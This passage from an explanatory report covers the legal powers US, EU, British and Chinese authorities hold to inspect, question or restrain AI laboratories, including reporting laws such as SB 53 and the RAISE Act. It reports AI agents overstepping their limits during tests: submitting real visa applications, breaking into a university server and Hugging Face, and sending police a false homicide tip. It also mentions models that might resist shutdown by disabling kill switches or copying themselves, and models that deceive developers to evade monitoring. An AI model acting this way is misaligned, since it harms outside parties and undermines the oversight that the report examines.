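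Under the section, officials must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and establish that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. If a company asks for confidentiality, officials may not disclose what it tells them unless the President finds that secrecy would harm national defence. FindLaw's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* sets out the penalties for officials who break this rule and the right of witnesses to have a lawyer. The section's use of the word "premises" probably doesn't allow entry without a warrant, because the workplace safety law in *Barlow's* also authorised entry and the Court still required a warrant.

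Congress must renew the Act regularly, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gave its expiry date as 30 September 2026. President Trump invoked it for oil production on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, so the government evidently considers it still in force. Congress has let it lapse before, most recently in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. But under section 705 the power lasts for two years after the Act ends, so a lapse would probably not help a laboratory that had already received a demand.

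### The reporting rule that Commerce never finished

President Biden used section 705 of the Defense Production Act for AI in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training, how they protected model weights, and the results of safety tests. Companies with very large computing clusters were to report each cluster's location and computing power. In January 2024, the White House said that Commerce was using the Act to obtain information from developers.

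In September 2024 Commerce proposed to make the reports quarterly. A company would have had to report if it planned, within six months, to do either of two things:

- train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros);
- acquire or run a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with its machines connected at more than 300 gigabits per second.

An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at a precision commonly used in training, so the second threshold was equivalent to about 100,000 of these chips. At full speed, such a cluster would need 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or nearly 12 days, to reach the first threshold. Training runs rarely use more than half of a cluster's theoretical speed, so a month is more realistic. The Commerce Department expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds at first.

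The imaginary laboratory, with its million chips, would have had to report its cluster and its large training run. The reports might have led officials to ask what the other 700,000 chips were doing. But three mathematicians using an existing model would not have crossed either threshold, so the code-breaking could have gone unreported.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and Commerce never finished the rule. Republican critics and some industry groups had argued that Congress passed the Defense Production Act to secure supplies in an emergency, and that Biden was stretching it to regulate software. No court decided whether they were right. The revocation did not change section 705, so a president could order similar reports again without new legislation.

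### Inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at commercial nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two per site. NRC rules have long required plants to give inspectors office space and the same prompt access as plant employees, subject to safety and security checks. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is on the way unless the inspector asks them to.

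Much of the inspectors' power comes from the operating licence. A company can't legally run a reactor without one, and the NRC can suspend it, so refusing entry would put the business at risk. An AI laboratory needs no federal licence to train a model. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that protecting intellectual property is no excuse for keeping inspectors out. In a New York Times report republished by The Indian Express, she points out that nuclear and aviation companies also care about intellectual property, yet still give inspectors access. She is right that confidentiality rules can do much to protect it, but nuclear and aviation regulators can also shut companies down.

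The NRC can also afford specialists. It has more than 2,000 staff and a budget of over $900 million, compared with CAISI's $10 million. A resident inspector trains for a long time and then spends years at the same plant, which makes changes easier to notice. An AI inspector would need similar familiarity with a laboratory's code and project names, but the laboratories could offer the same person a much higher salary.

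### Inspectors at pathogen laboratories

Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens are a closer comparison, because they also do research. The Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run together, keeps a list of roughly 60 organisms and toxins, including anthrax and Ebola. Any laboratory that wants to keep one must register, record who uses it and normally have the FBI check everyone with access. Inspectors may arrive without notice and copy the records. They are trained in biosafety and know what to look for and where, because the registration lists the material and the rooms where staff may handle it.

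Congress could list AI models above a certain size and the chips that train them. Inspectors could count the chips fairly easily. Model weights are more like pathogens than uranium, because a person can copy them and leave the original in place, just as a person can grow a new culture from a tiny sample. Counting the declared copies therefore can't show that there are no others. In 2014 government scientists found vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room near Washington. The inspection system had missed them for years because nobody had declared them.

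Code-breaking would be even harder to put on a list of controlled materials. A rule could require laboratories to register work on it, but mathematicians can do some of that work on paper, and a general-purpose model may become good at code-breaking without anyone intending it.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Several bills in the U.S. Congress would create comparable powers over AI. Of these, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would give officials the broadest access to a laboratory's files. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not release the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million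 a day.

The bill contains no right to inspect premises, but officials could ask for the weights and code and run the model themselves, which is more useful than seeing the servers. The duty to participate covers a developer that has only begun a training run, so a laboratory could not avoid it by keeping the model internal. Officials would still have to know that the model existed before they could ask for it. The department would also have to guard its copy of the weights, which would give thieves a second target, though it has long experience of guarding nuclear weapon designs.

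Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reports that when the senators introduced the bill, the White House was warning that regulation could slow innovation and help China compete. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* shows that, as of June 2026, the bill's latest recorded action was its referral to committee in September 2025.

### The FRONTIER Act

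The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would leave most of the inspecting to private organisations. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. Large developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office.

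The verifier would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including those for internal models. It would send the government a report at least every six months, and officials could ask for the supporting material or order an extra assessment. A developer that denied access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. But officials would have no right to enter the laboratory, which would choose and pay its verifier, as companies do with financial auditors. The bill tries to address this conflict of interest by letting Commerce revoke licences and having Congress's auditors report on the verifiers' independence.

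The verifier would judge how well the laboratory manages catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It would ask about code-breaking only if it thought the research could contribute to something on that scale, such as a cyber weapon. Developers would also have to register and list their offices, but they would not have to list their data centers on the registration form, which would make the form less useful for checking that an inventory was complete.

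Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier, before a catastrophe is imminent. The main objection is that the bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project objects that an earlier draft would turn a minimum set by the states into a federal maximum. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and that the various AI bills could be combined for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

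### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill introduced by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, is the only one of the three bills that mentions on-site inspection by officials. It would require developers to be able to shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. Once the company confirmed that it had obeyed, officials would check by audit, remote data, on-site inspection or other forensic review. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day.

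The department could also issue subpoenas and conduct investigations, which might reveal more about what a laboratory was doing. But the bill covers companies that offer a model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A laboratory could argue that the bill did not cover a model it had never released, however dangerous the model was.

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that businesses that depend on a model may worry about losing it at short notice. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the technical objection that advanced models may resist a shutdown by disabling the switch or copying themselves across the internet. An inspector sent to confirm a shutdown would then have to look for copies, some of which might be on computers the laboratory does not own.

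## What must a laboratory report without being asked?

Since January 2026, the developers of the largest AI models have had to report certain accidents and risks to the State of California, even without a subpoena. New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Federal law does not require such reports, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), although the White House has been telling laboratories since October that reporting is "not optional".

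### California's SB 53

The California law, known as SB 53, applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward that total. Some duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

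Frontier developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident", according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025):

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals model weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

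SB 53 sets the same threshold for a catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control.

The developer must report an incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

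These definitions leave out a lot. The theft of the weights of a laboratory's best model would not be reportable under the first category unless somebody got hurt. OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face probably didn't qualify either, though the fourth category is open to argument. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways of adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the definitions, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The state announced next steps on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), but only the legislature can change the definitions.

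SB 53 also covers internal deployment, which most pre-release testing misses. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The developer writes both the assessment and the summary, and SB 53 gives the office no right to see the underlying tests.

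The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report an incident or send a summary, or that breaks its own published safety framework. That sum would be trivial for OpenAI or Anthropic. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but do not face this penalty.

The imaginary laboratory would not have to tell California how many training runs it had under way, though the Commerce Department's abandoned rule might have revealed the number. It probably would not have to report the code-breaking either. Three mathematicians are supervising the model as it attacks an encryption method, so their work would not fit the law's description of a cyberattack without human oversight.

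### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The amendments made it similar to SB 53, and the text on the New York State Senate's website lists the same four kinds of incident. The two laws differ mainly in how each state enforces them.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
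|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | The same, if developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Deadline for imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
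| Summaries of internal risk | Every three months, or a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or a schedule the office agrees to |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |

New York's deadline is shorter and also stricter about when it starts. The 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't gain time by prolonging an internal debate about how to classify the event.

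The Department of Financial Services, which mainly regulates banks and insurers, also has broad power to make rules under the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must file a statement of their owners, contacts and New York offices with the new office and pay a share of that office's costs. The statement does not have to list data centers.

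### Federal action against state laws

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) explains that overriding a state law still requires the task force to win in court or Congress to act.

In its best-known case, the department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). Colorado replaced the law before any ruling. The White House also opposed a Utah bill that would have required incident reports and protected whistleblowers. Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order* (2026) reported that the White House called the bill "unfixable" in a memo but offered no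 legal argument.

None of this has changed SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) noted in late November that the main federal attempts to override state AI laws were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed FTC statement, none of which is a statute. The FRONTIER Act could do more, because it would bar new state duties on incident reporting. But Representative Trahan's office proposed in a 19 November summary to let more protective state laws stand.

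### The visa applications

On 9 October 2026, five days after Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, Anthropic published a report on incidents in which its models had misused real websites during tests. In one test, an unreleased model had to fill in a practice version of a government form. After the practice version failed to load or the model accidentally closed it, the model found the real form and submitted it several times, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

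Anthropic did not name the agency, but the State Department said it had received 20 visa applications from the company's models. All were incomplete, so nobody processed them. An official dated 19 to August 2025 and one to May 2026, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), citing The New York Times, places all 20 between May and August 2026. Anthropic discovered them in late September, more than a year after most were filed if the official is right.

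SB 53 did not require Anthropic to report the applications, since they hurt nobody. The Force nevertheless responded sternly, describing the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems", while the State Department said nobody had hacked its systems. Jay Clayton, who heads the Force, said the Force had told Anthropic to help those affected and patch their systems. Patching made sense for a university server whose security flaw another Anthropic model had exploited, but less sense for a public form that had merely accepted what a model typed into it.

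### The Force's reporting system

The Force also used Anthropic's disclosure to tell the whole industry that companies must disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent similar incidents. Its leaders warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official on the Force, is to build the reporting system, which should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. This list is much broader than California's, but the Force has not said how serious a problem must be before a laboratory has to report it, or what counts as a delay in reporting.

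The Force's statement includes no penalty for late reports. According to Stan, the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October, and two days later Clayton still described mandatory reporting as under consideration. A laboratory that reported nothing would therefore not break any federal reporting law, though it would annoy officials who could cause it problems in other ways. Lying in answer to the Force's questions could be a crime under the false statements law.

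### What employees may say

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, or that the law has been violated, they may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The developer may not punish them for doing so or use a contract to prevent it.

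If a dismissed employee sues and shows that their report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and tell the person who made a report each month what they have done about it.

A mathematician on the secret code-breaking project would probably not be one of these employees. California's general whistleblower law protects other staff who report what they reasonably believe is illegal, but the project is legal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

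The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people and more subjects. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and the Senate referred it to committee. It would protect employees and contractors who report that an AI company has broken federal law or failed to address a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security. Code-breaking might count as a danger to national security. Until Congress passes the bill, staff elsewhere depend on narrower laws, such as the one that protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud.

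Confidentiality agreements also discourage people from talking. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the condition. Employees are still routinely asked to promise to keep trade secrets. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833, a company can't hold an employee liable for revealing a trade secret in confidence to an official, if the employee does so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The statute would not protect an engineer who revealed a lawful project because it worried her.

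Classified work restricts disclosure even more. Under 18 U.S.C. 798, anyone who gives classified information about codes to an unauthorised person can go to prison for up to ten years. If the NSA paid for the code-breaking and classified it, the mathematicians could take their concerns to an inspector general or the intelligence committees in Congress, but not to California's attorney general. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

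### Incidents that nobody notices

A duty to report does little good if the laboratory doesn't know about the incident. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July 2026 and found that its models had committed break-ins during tests as early as April. It had meant to run those tests without internet access, so it had little reason to look for outside victims. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* shows the scale of the search.

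California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a laboratory that never searched its transcripts might never have to report anything. One that searched thoroughly would find more incidents and might look more dangerous than its competitors. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that an AI expert interviewed by Reuters suspects the leading companies have had other incidents that they have not detected or disclosed.

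The laboratory then has to decide whether the event is reportable, and people can disagree in good faith. When an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, the website's filter marked it as spam and no detective saw it. Anthropic listed the incident among cases with "minimal real-world impact". The police called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

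Finally, both state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. But an official who has only the company's report can't easily tell whether it is true. The Force is considering how to verify safety claims independently. Scott Kupor, one of its leaders, said the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work", according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

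### Is mandatory reporting a good idea?

California's legislature argued in SB 53 that voluntary disclosure was too inconsistent, and that officials needed timely information to respond to new dangers. A common duty also puts an honest laboratory at less of a disadvantage, because its competitors must report too. And an agency that receives every laboratory's reports can spot a shared cause. All four cases in Anthropic's transcript search came from tests built by the same outside company, so if that company had other customers, an agency could have warned them.

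Critics worry that agencies would get too many reports. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the FRONTIER Act, argues that the bill would require a report within 72 hours whenever a model broke out of its test environment, even if it did no harm. American rules against money laundering show the risk. Banks, casinos, money transfer companies and securities firms must report suspicious transactions, and they have good reason to report doubtful cases to protect themselves. They filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Michael's system could have the same problem if it does cover jailbreaks, which users of public models find all the time.

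Compulsory reports may also be less candid. Clayton says he wants a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with the companies, but the chairman of the FTC, which is investigating two of them, helps lead the Force. A laboratory's lawyers might interpret "incident" narrowly or advise engineers not to write down their suspicions. This objection applies more to the Force's vague demand than to the state laws, which at least specify what a laboratory must report and what it risks by not doing so.

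The number of reports is easier to control. The Food and Drug Administration requires makers of medical devices to report deaths and serious injuries individually, but lets them report many malfunctions in quarterly batches. AI laboratories could likewise report a break-in within days and list harmless escapes from test environments every three months. Officials would then learn of near misses, which SB 53 mostly leaves out, without processing a separate report for each one.

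## What can authorities in Europe, Britain and China demand?

If the imaginary laboratory sells its models in Europe, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can require it to explain how it trained and tested them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. Developers have had to follow these rules since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

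### Four powers under the EU AI Act

The Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that the AI Office prefers to start with informal technical talks. If the talks are not enough, the Office can use four powers.

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents that the Act makes developers keep, and any other information it needs to check that they comply. The documents must state how much computing a model's training used and how long it took, which would help an official check the imaginary laboratory's account of its large training run. A developer can face a fine for an incomplete or false answer.

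If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm across the EU, such as major cyberattacks or a loss of control over the model. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

Article 92 mentions access through an API (a connection that lets software send questions to a model) and to source code. Under its *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can go much further and order access to the model weights, to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and at every level that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators did, which keeps the developer from learning the test questions. When choosing experts, the Commission must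 consider their contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months, which may rule out some of the people who know the models best.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, if there appears to be an infringement, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

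Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million for refusing access to a model. Before any fine, it would have at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. It could challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

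Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. But none of the four articles lets officials enter a building. The Commission's AI evaluators depend on the developer to give them access, unlike its competition inspectors, who can search a company's offices and seal its rooms. If a laboratory refused to hand over its weights, the Commission could fine it and take its model off the European market, but could not seize the weights.

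### Models that have not reached the market

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company made them. If a European army used a special version of a chatbot only for planning operations, the AI Office could not examine that system, but it could still examine the general-purpose model the developer sold to other customers.

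It is unclear whether the EU rules cover a model that its developer never releases. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk, which is generally 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. This notification can be due long before release. Article 55 also requires developers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use.

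The Act's preamble supports both sides. It says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but also that the definition should exclude models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping. The three mathematicians at the imaginary laboratory would say that their code-breaking is research, and they would probably be right. The laboratory would have a weaker argument if hundreds of its engineers used the same model every day to write software for customers.

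### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, which American regulators are also investigating, have turned this uncertainty into a dispute. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that both companies told the Commission about the break-ins before they became public.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. One set covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered training data and copyright, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe*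 (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report from five days later that the AI Office had written to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

Their answers did not settle the matter. In November Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the Commission still lacked a complete picture and had sent both companies more specific questions on the 6th. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. She complained that the Commission sometimes learned of incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes seemed not to know what their own agents were doing, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. (Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU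 Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the questions about the incidents to October.)

KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the two companies' replies to the European Commission's requests for information arrived on 24 November. Bloomberg's sources expect the Commission to open formal proceedings in December or January. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that, as of 6 December, the Commission said it was still assessing the replies and had "only sent requests for information", so it has apparently not yet ordered access to either company's models. Before the Commission's powers took effect, a spokesperson had promised to secure access to Anthropic's Mythos "if needed", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

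Several lawyers doubt that the Act covers break-ins during tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* answered that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. This reading seems too broad, because the Act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and nobody supplied Hugging Face with the agent that broke into it.

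The Commission may have a stronger case under Article 55. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which fits Article 55's reference to development. The companies could reply that the exclusion for testing takes precedence. If the courts accepted only the official's theory, the Commission could examine an unreleased model only after it had escaped.

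### The search of X's offices in Paris

European police can enter a company's premises if they suspect a crime. On 3 February 2026 the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office searched the Paris offices of X, a social network in the same group as xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. The cyber unit of the Gendarmerie, one of France's two national police forces, joined the search, and Europol, the EU's police agency, was present.

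The investigation began in January 2025, after a French lawmaker complained that X's algorithms were biased. Prosecutors widened it after Grok produced Holocaust denial, which is a crime in France, and sexual deepfakes, according to Associated Press' *Paris prosecutors raid X offices* (2026). The prosecutor's statement, printed in BetaNews' *French authorities summon Elon Musk after raiding X offices* (2026), lists these suspected offences:

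- complicity in possessing child sexual abuse images, and in distributing them as an organised group;
- violating people's rights over their own image through sexual deepfakes;
- denying crimes against humanity;
- fraudulently extracting data from a computer system and falsifying how one works, both as an organised group;
- running an illegal online platform as an organised group.

X denied wrongdoing and called the search of its French offices "law enforcement theater" (Vandoorne and Haq, 2026, *French offices of Elon Musk's X platform raided by Paris cybercrime unit*). Prosecutors summoned employees as witnesses and invited Elon Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, but Musk did not appear.

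On 7 May the prosecutor's office announced that investigating judges were taking over. It asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp, xAI and its holding company under formal investigation, which would make them official suspects but would not yet be a charge at trial. If those named ignored a summons, the judges could issue a warrant that would also place them under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026) reports that in August Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutor's cybercrime section, called for Musk's formal investigation in a forthcoming book.

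The prosecutor's statement did not mention what the officers took. They probably did not find Grok's weights, because xAI trained the model mainly in Memphis, Tennessee. French law lets officers copy data from remote servers that are accessible from a computer in the searched office, but they must follow international agreements if they know the servers are abroad. A search of Mistral, a French laboratory based in Paris, could produce much more, since its researchers can presumably open the code and transcripts directly from their computers.

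### What British officials can compel

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers and has no legal power to demand a model. It therefore could not overrule the US government's request in September that American officials test new models first.

Other British authorities can compel companies to provide information, but Parliament gave them these powers for other purposes. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a minister can send an information notice to anyone who may know something relevant to a sensitive takeover or purchase of assets. Ignoring the notice without a reasonable excuse is a crime. If a foreign fund wanted to buy a third of the imaginary laboratory's British subsidiary, the minister could ask what the subsidiary was researching. The minister could not use this power without a deal of some kind.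 The Act does not cover Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, now the largest laboratory in Britain, because it reaches back only to deals completed since November 2020.

The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, can order a company to allow an inspection of how it handles personal data, and can ask a judge for a search warrant. In March 2018 the office announced that it wanted to search the offices of Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy suspected of misusing data from Facebook, and got a warrant about four days later. According to the Associated Press, the office is now investigating how X and xAI used personal data to develop and run the chatbot Grok, and Ofcom, the media regulator, is investigating Grok separately. Large models learn from text full of personal details, so the office could ask about almost any laboratory's training data. It would have no reason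 to ask about code-breaking that involved only mathematics.

Britain's intelligence agencies have a more intrusive power under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. They can hack into computers when national security requires it, if a minister issues a warrant, which a senior judge must normally approve first. In principle, they could secretly copy a model or read a laboratory's transcripts. The government would have to show that this was necessary and proportionate, which would be difficult if the laboratory was willing to cooperate.

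### Registration and intelligence work in China

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Services that can influence public opinion, in practice including most chatbots, must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Under a technical standard, developers should prepare at least 2,000 test questions, many of them about political content. Officials can also inspect a service, and the company must explain its training data and algorithms and provide technical help.

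These rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese version of the imaginary laboratory would therefore not have to register the model its mathematicians used, as long as it did not offer that model to the public.

China's security officers have much broader powers. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep secret what they learn about it. With approval and identification, intelligence officers may enter restricted premises, question people and take documents. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, lets state security officers inspect an organisation's electronic equipment. A laboratory that wanted to refuse a demand would have little hope of persuading a court to protect it, even if, as some lawyers argue, Article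 7 is limited because officers still need a legal basis for each demand.

The public knows very little about how officials use these powers at AI laboratories. The duty of secrecy keeps companies from discussing requests, and the agencies do not publish them. Press reports in 2025 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, had restricted some employees' foreign travel suggest that officials take a close interest in the staff. Outsiders can't tell whether officials routinely examine unreleased models or have never asked for one.

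China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. Without that approval, the Chinese companies that received the Commission's requests may have to break Chinese law or risk a European fine.

### Who can see an unreleased model against its owner's will?

| | Who could compel access | When | Main obstacle |
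|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Prosecutors, consumer-protection regulators, officials studying defence industry | The model is relevant to a suspected offence or an authorised study | No general right to inspect AI research |
| European Union | The Commission; national police with legal authority | The Commission suspects a breach or a systemic risk; police suspect a crime | The exclusion for research before release |
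| Britain | Intelligence agencies; police with a warrant | National security or a suspected crime | No regulator with power over frontier models |
| China | Intelligence, state security and police officers | Security work or a suspected crime | Few legal obstacles, but practice is unknown |

Chinese security officers can probably get access to an unreleased model most easily. The European Commission has the most detailed rules for running and examining a model once it has access, but its authority is most doubtful before the model is released.

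Several governments may have power over the same laboratory. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, a parent company in California and customers throughout the EU. An American grand jury could subpoena Google for a model developed in London, while Britain's AI Security Institute, which is also in London, could only request it.

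## Can the government halt a line of private research?

Code-breaking research is legal in the United States, so an official who discovered the imaginary laboratory's secret project could not simply order it to stop. But the government found other ways to restrain private laboratories in 2026. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and later that year the NSA asked laboratories to pause their AI research on cryptography, the mathematics behind encryption.

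### The order of 12 June

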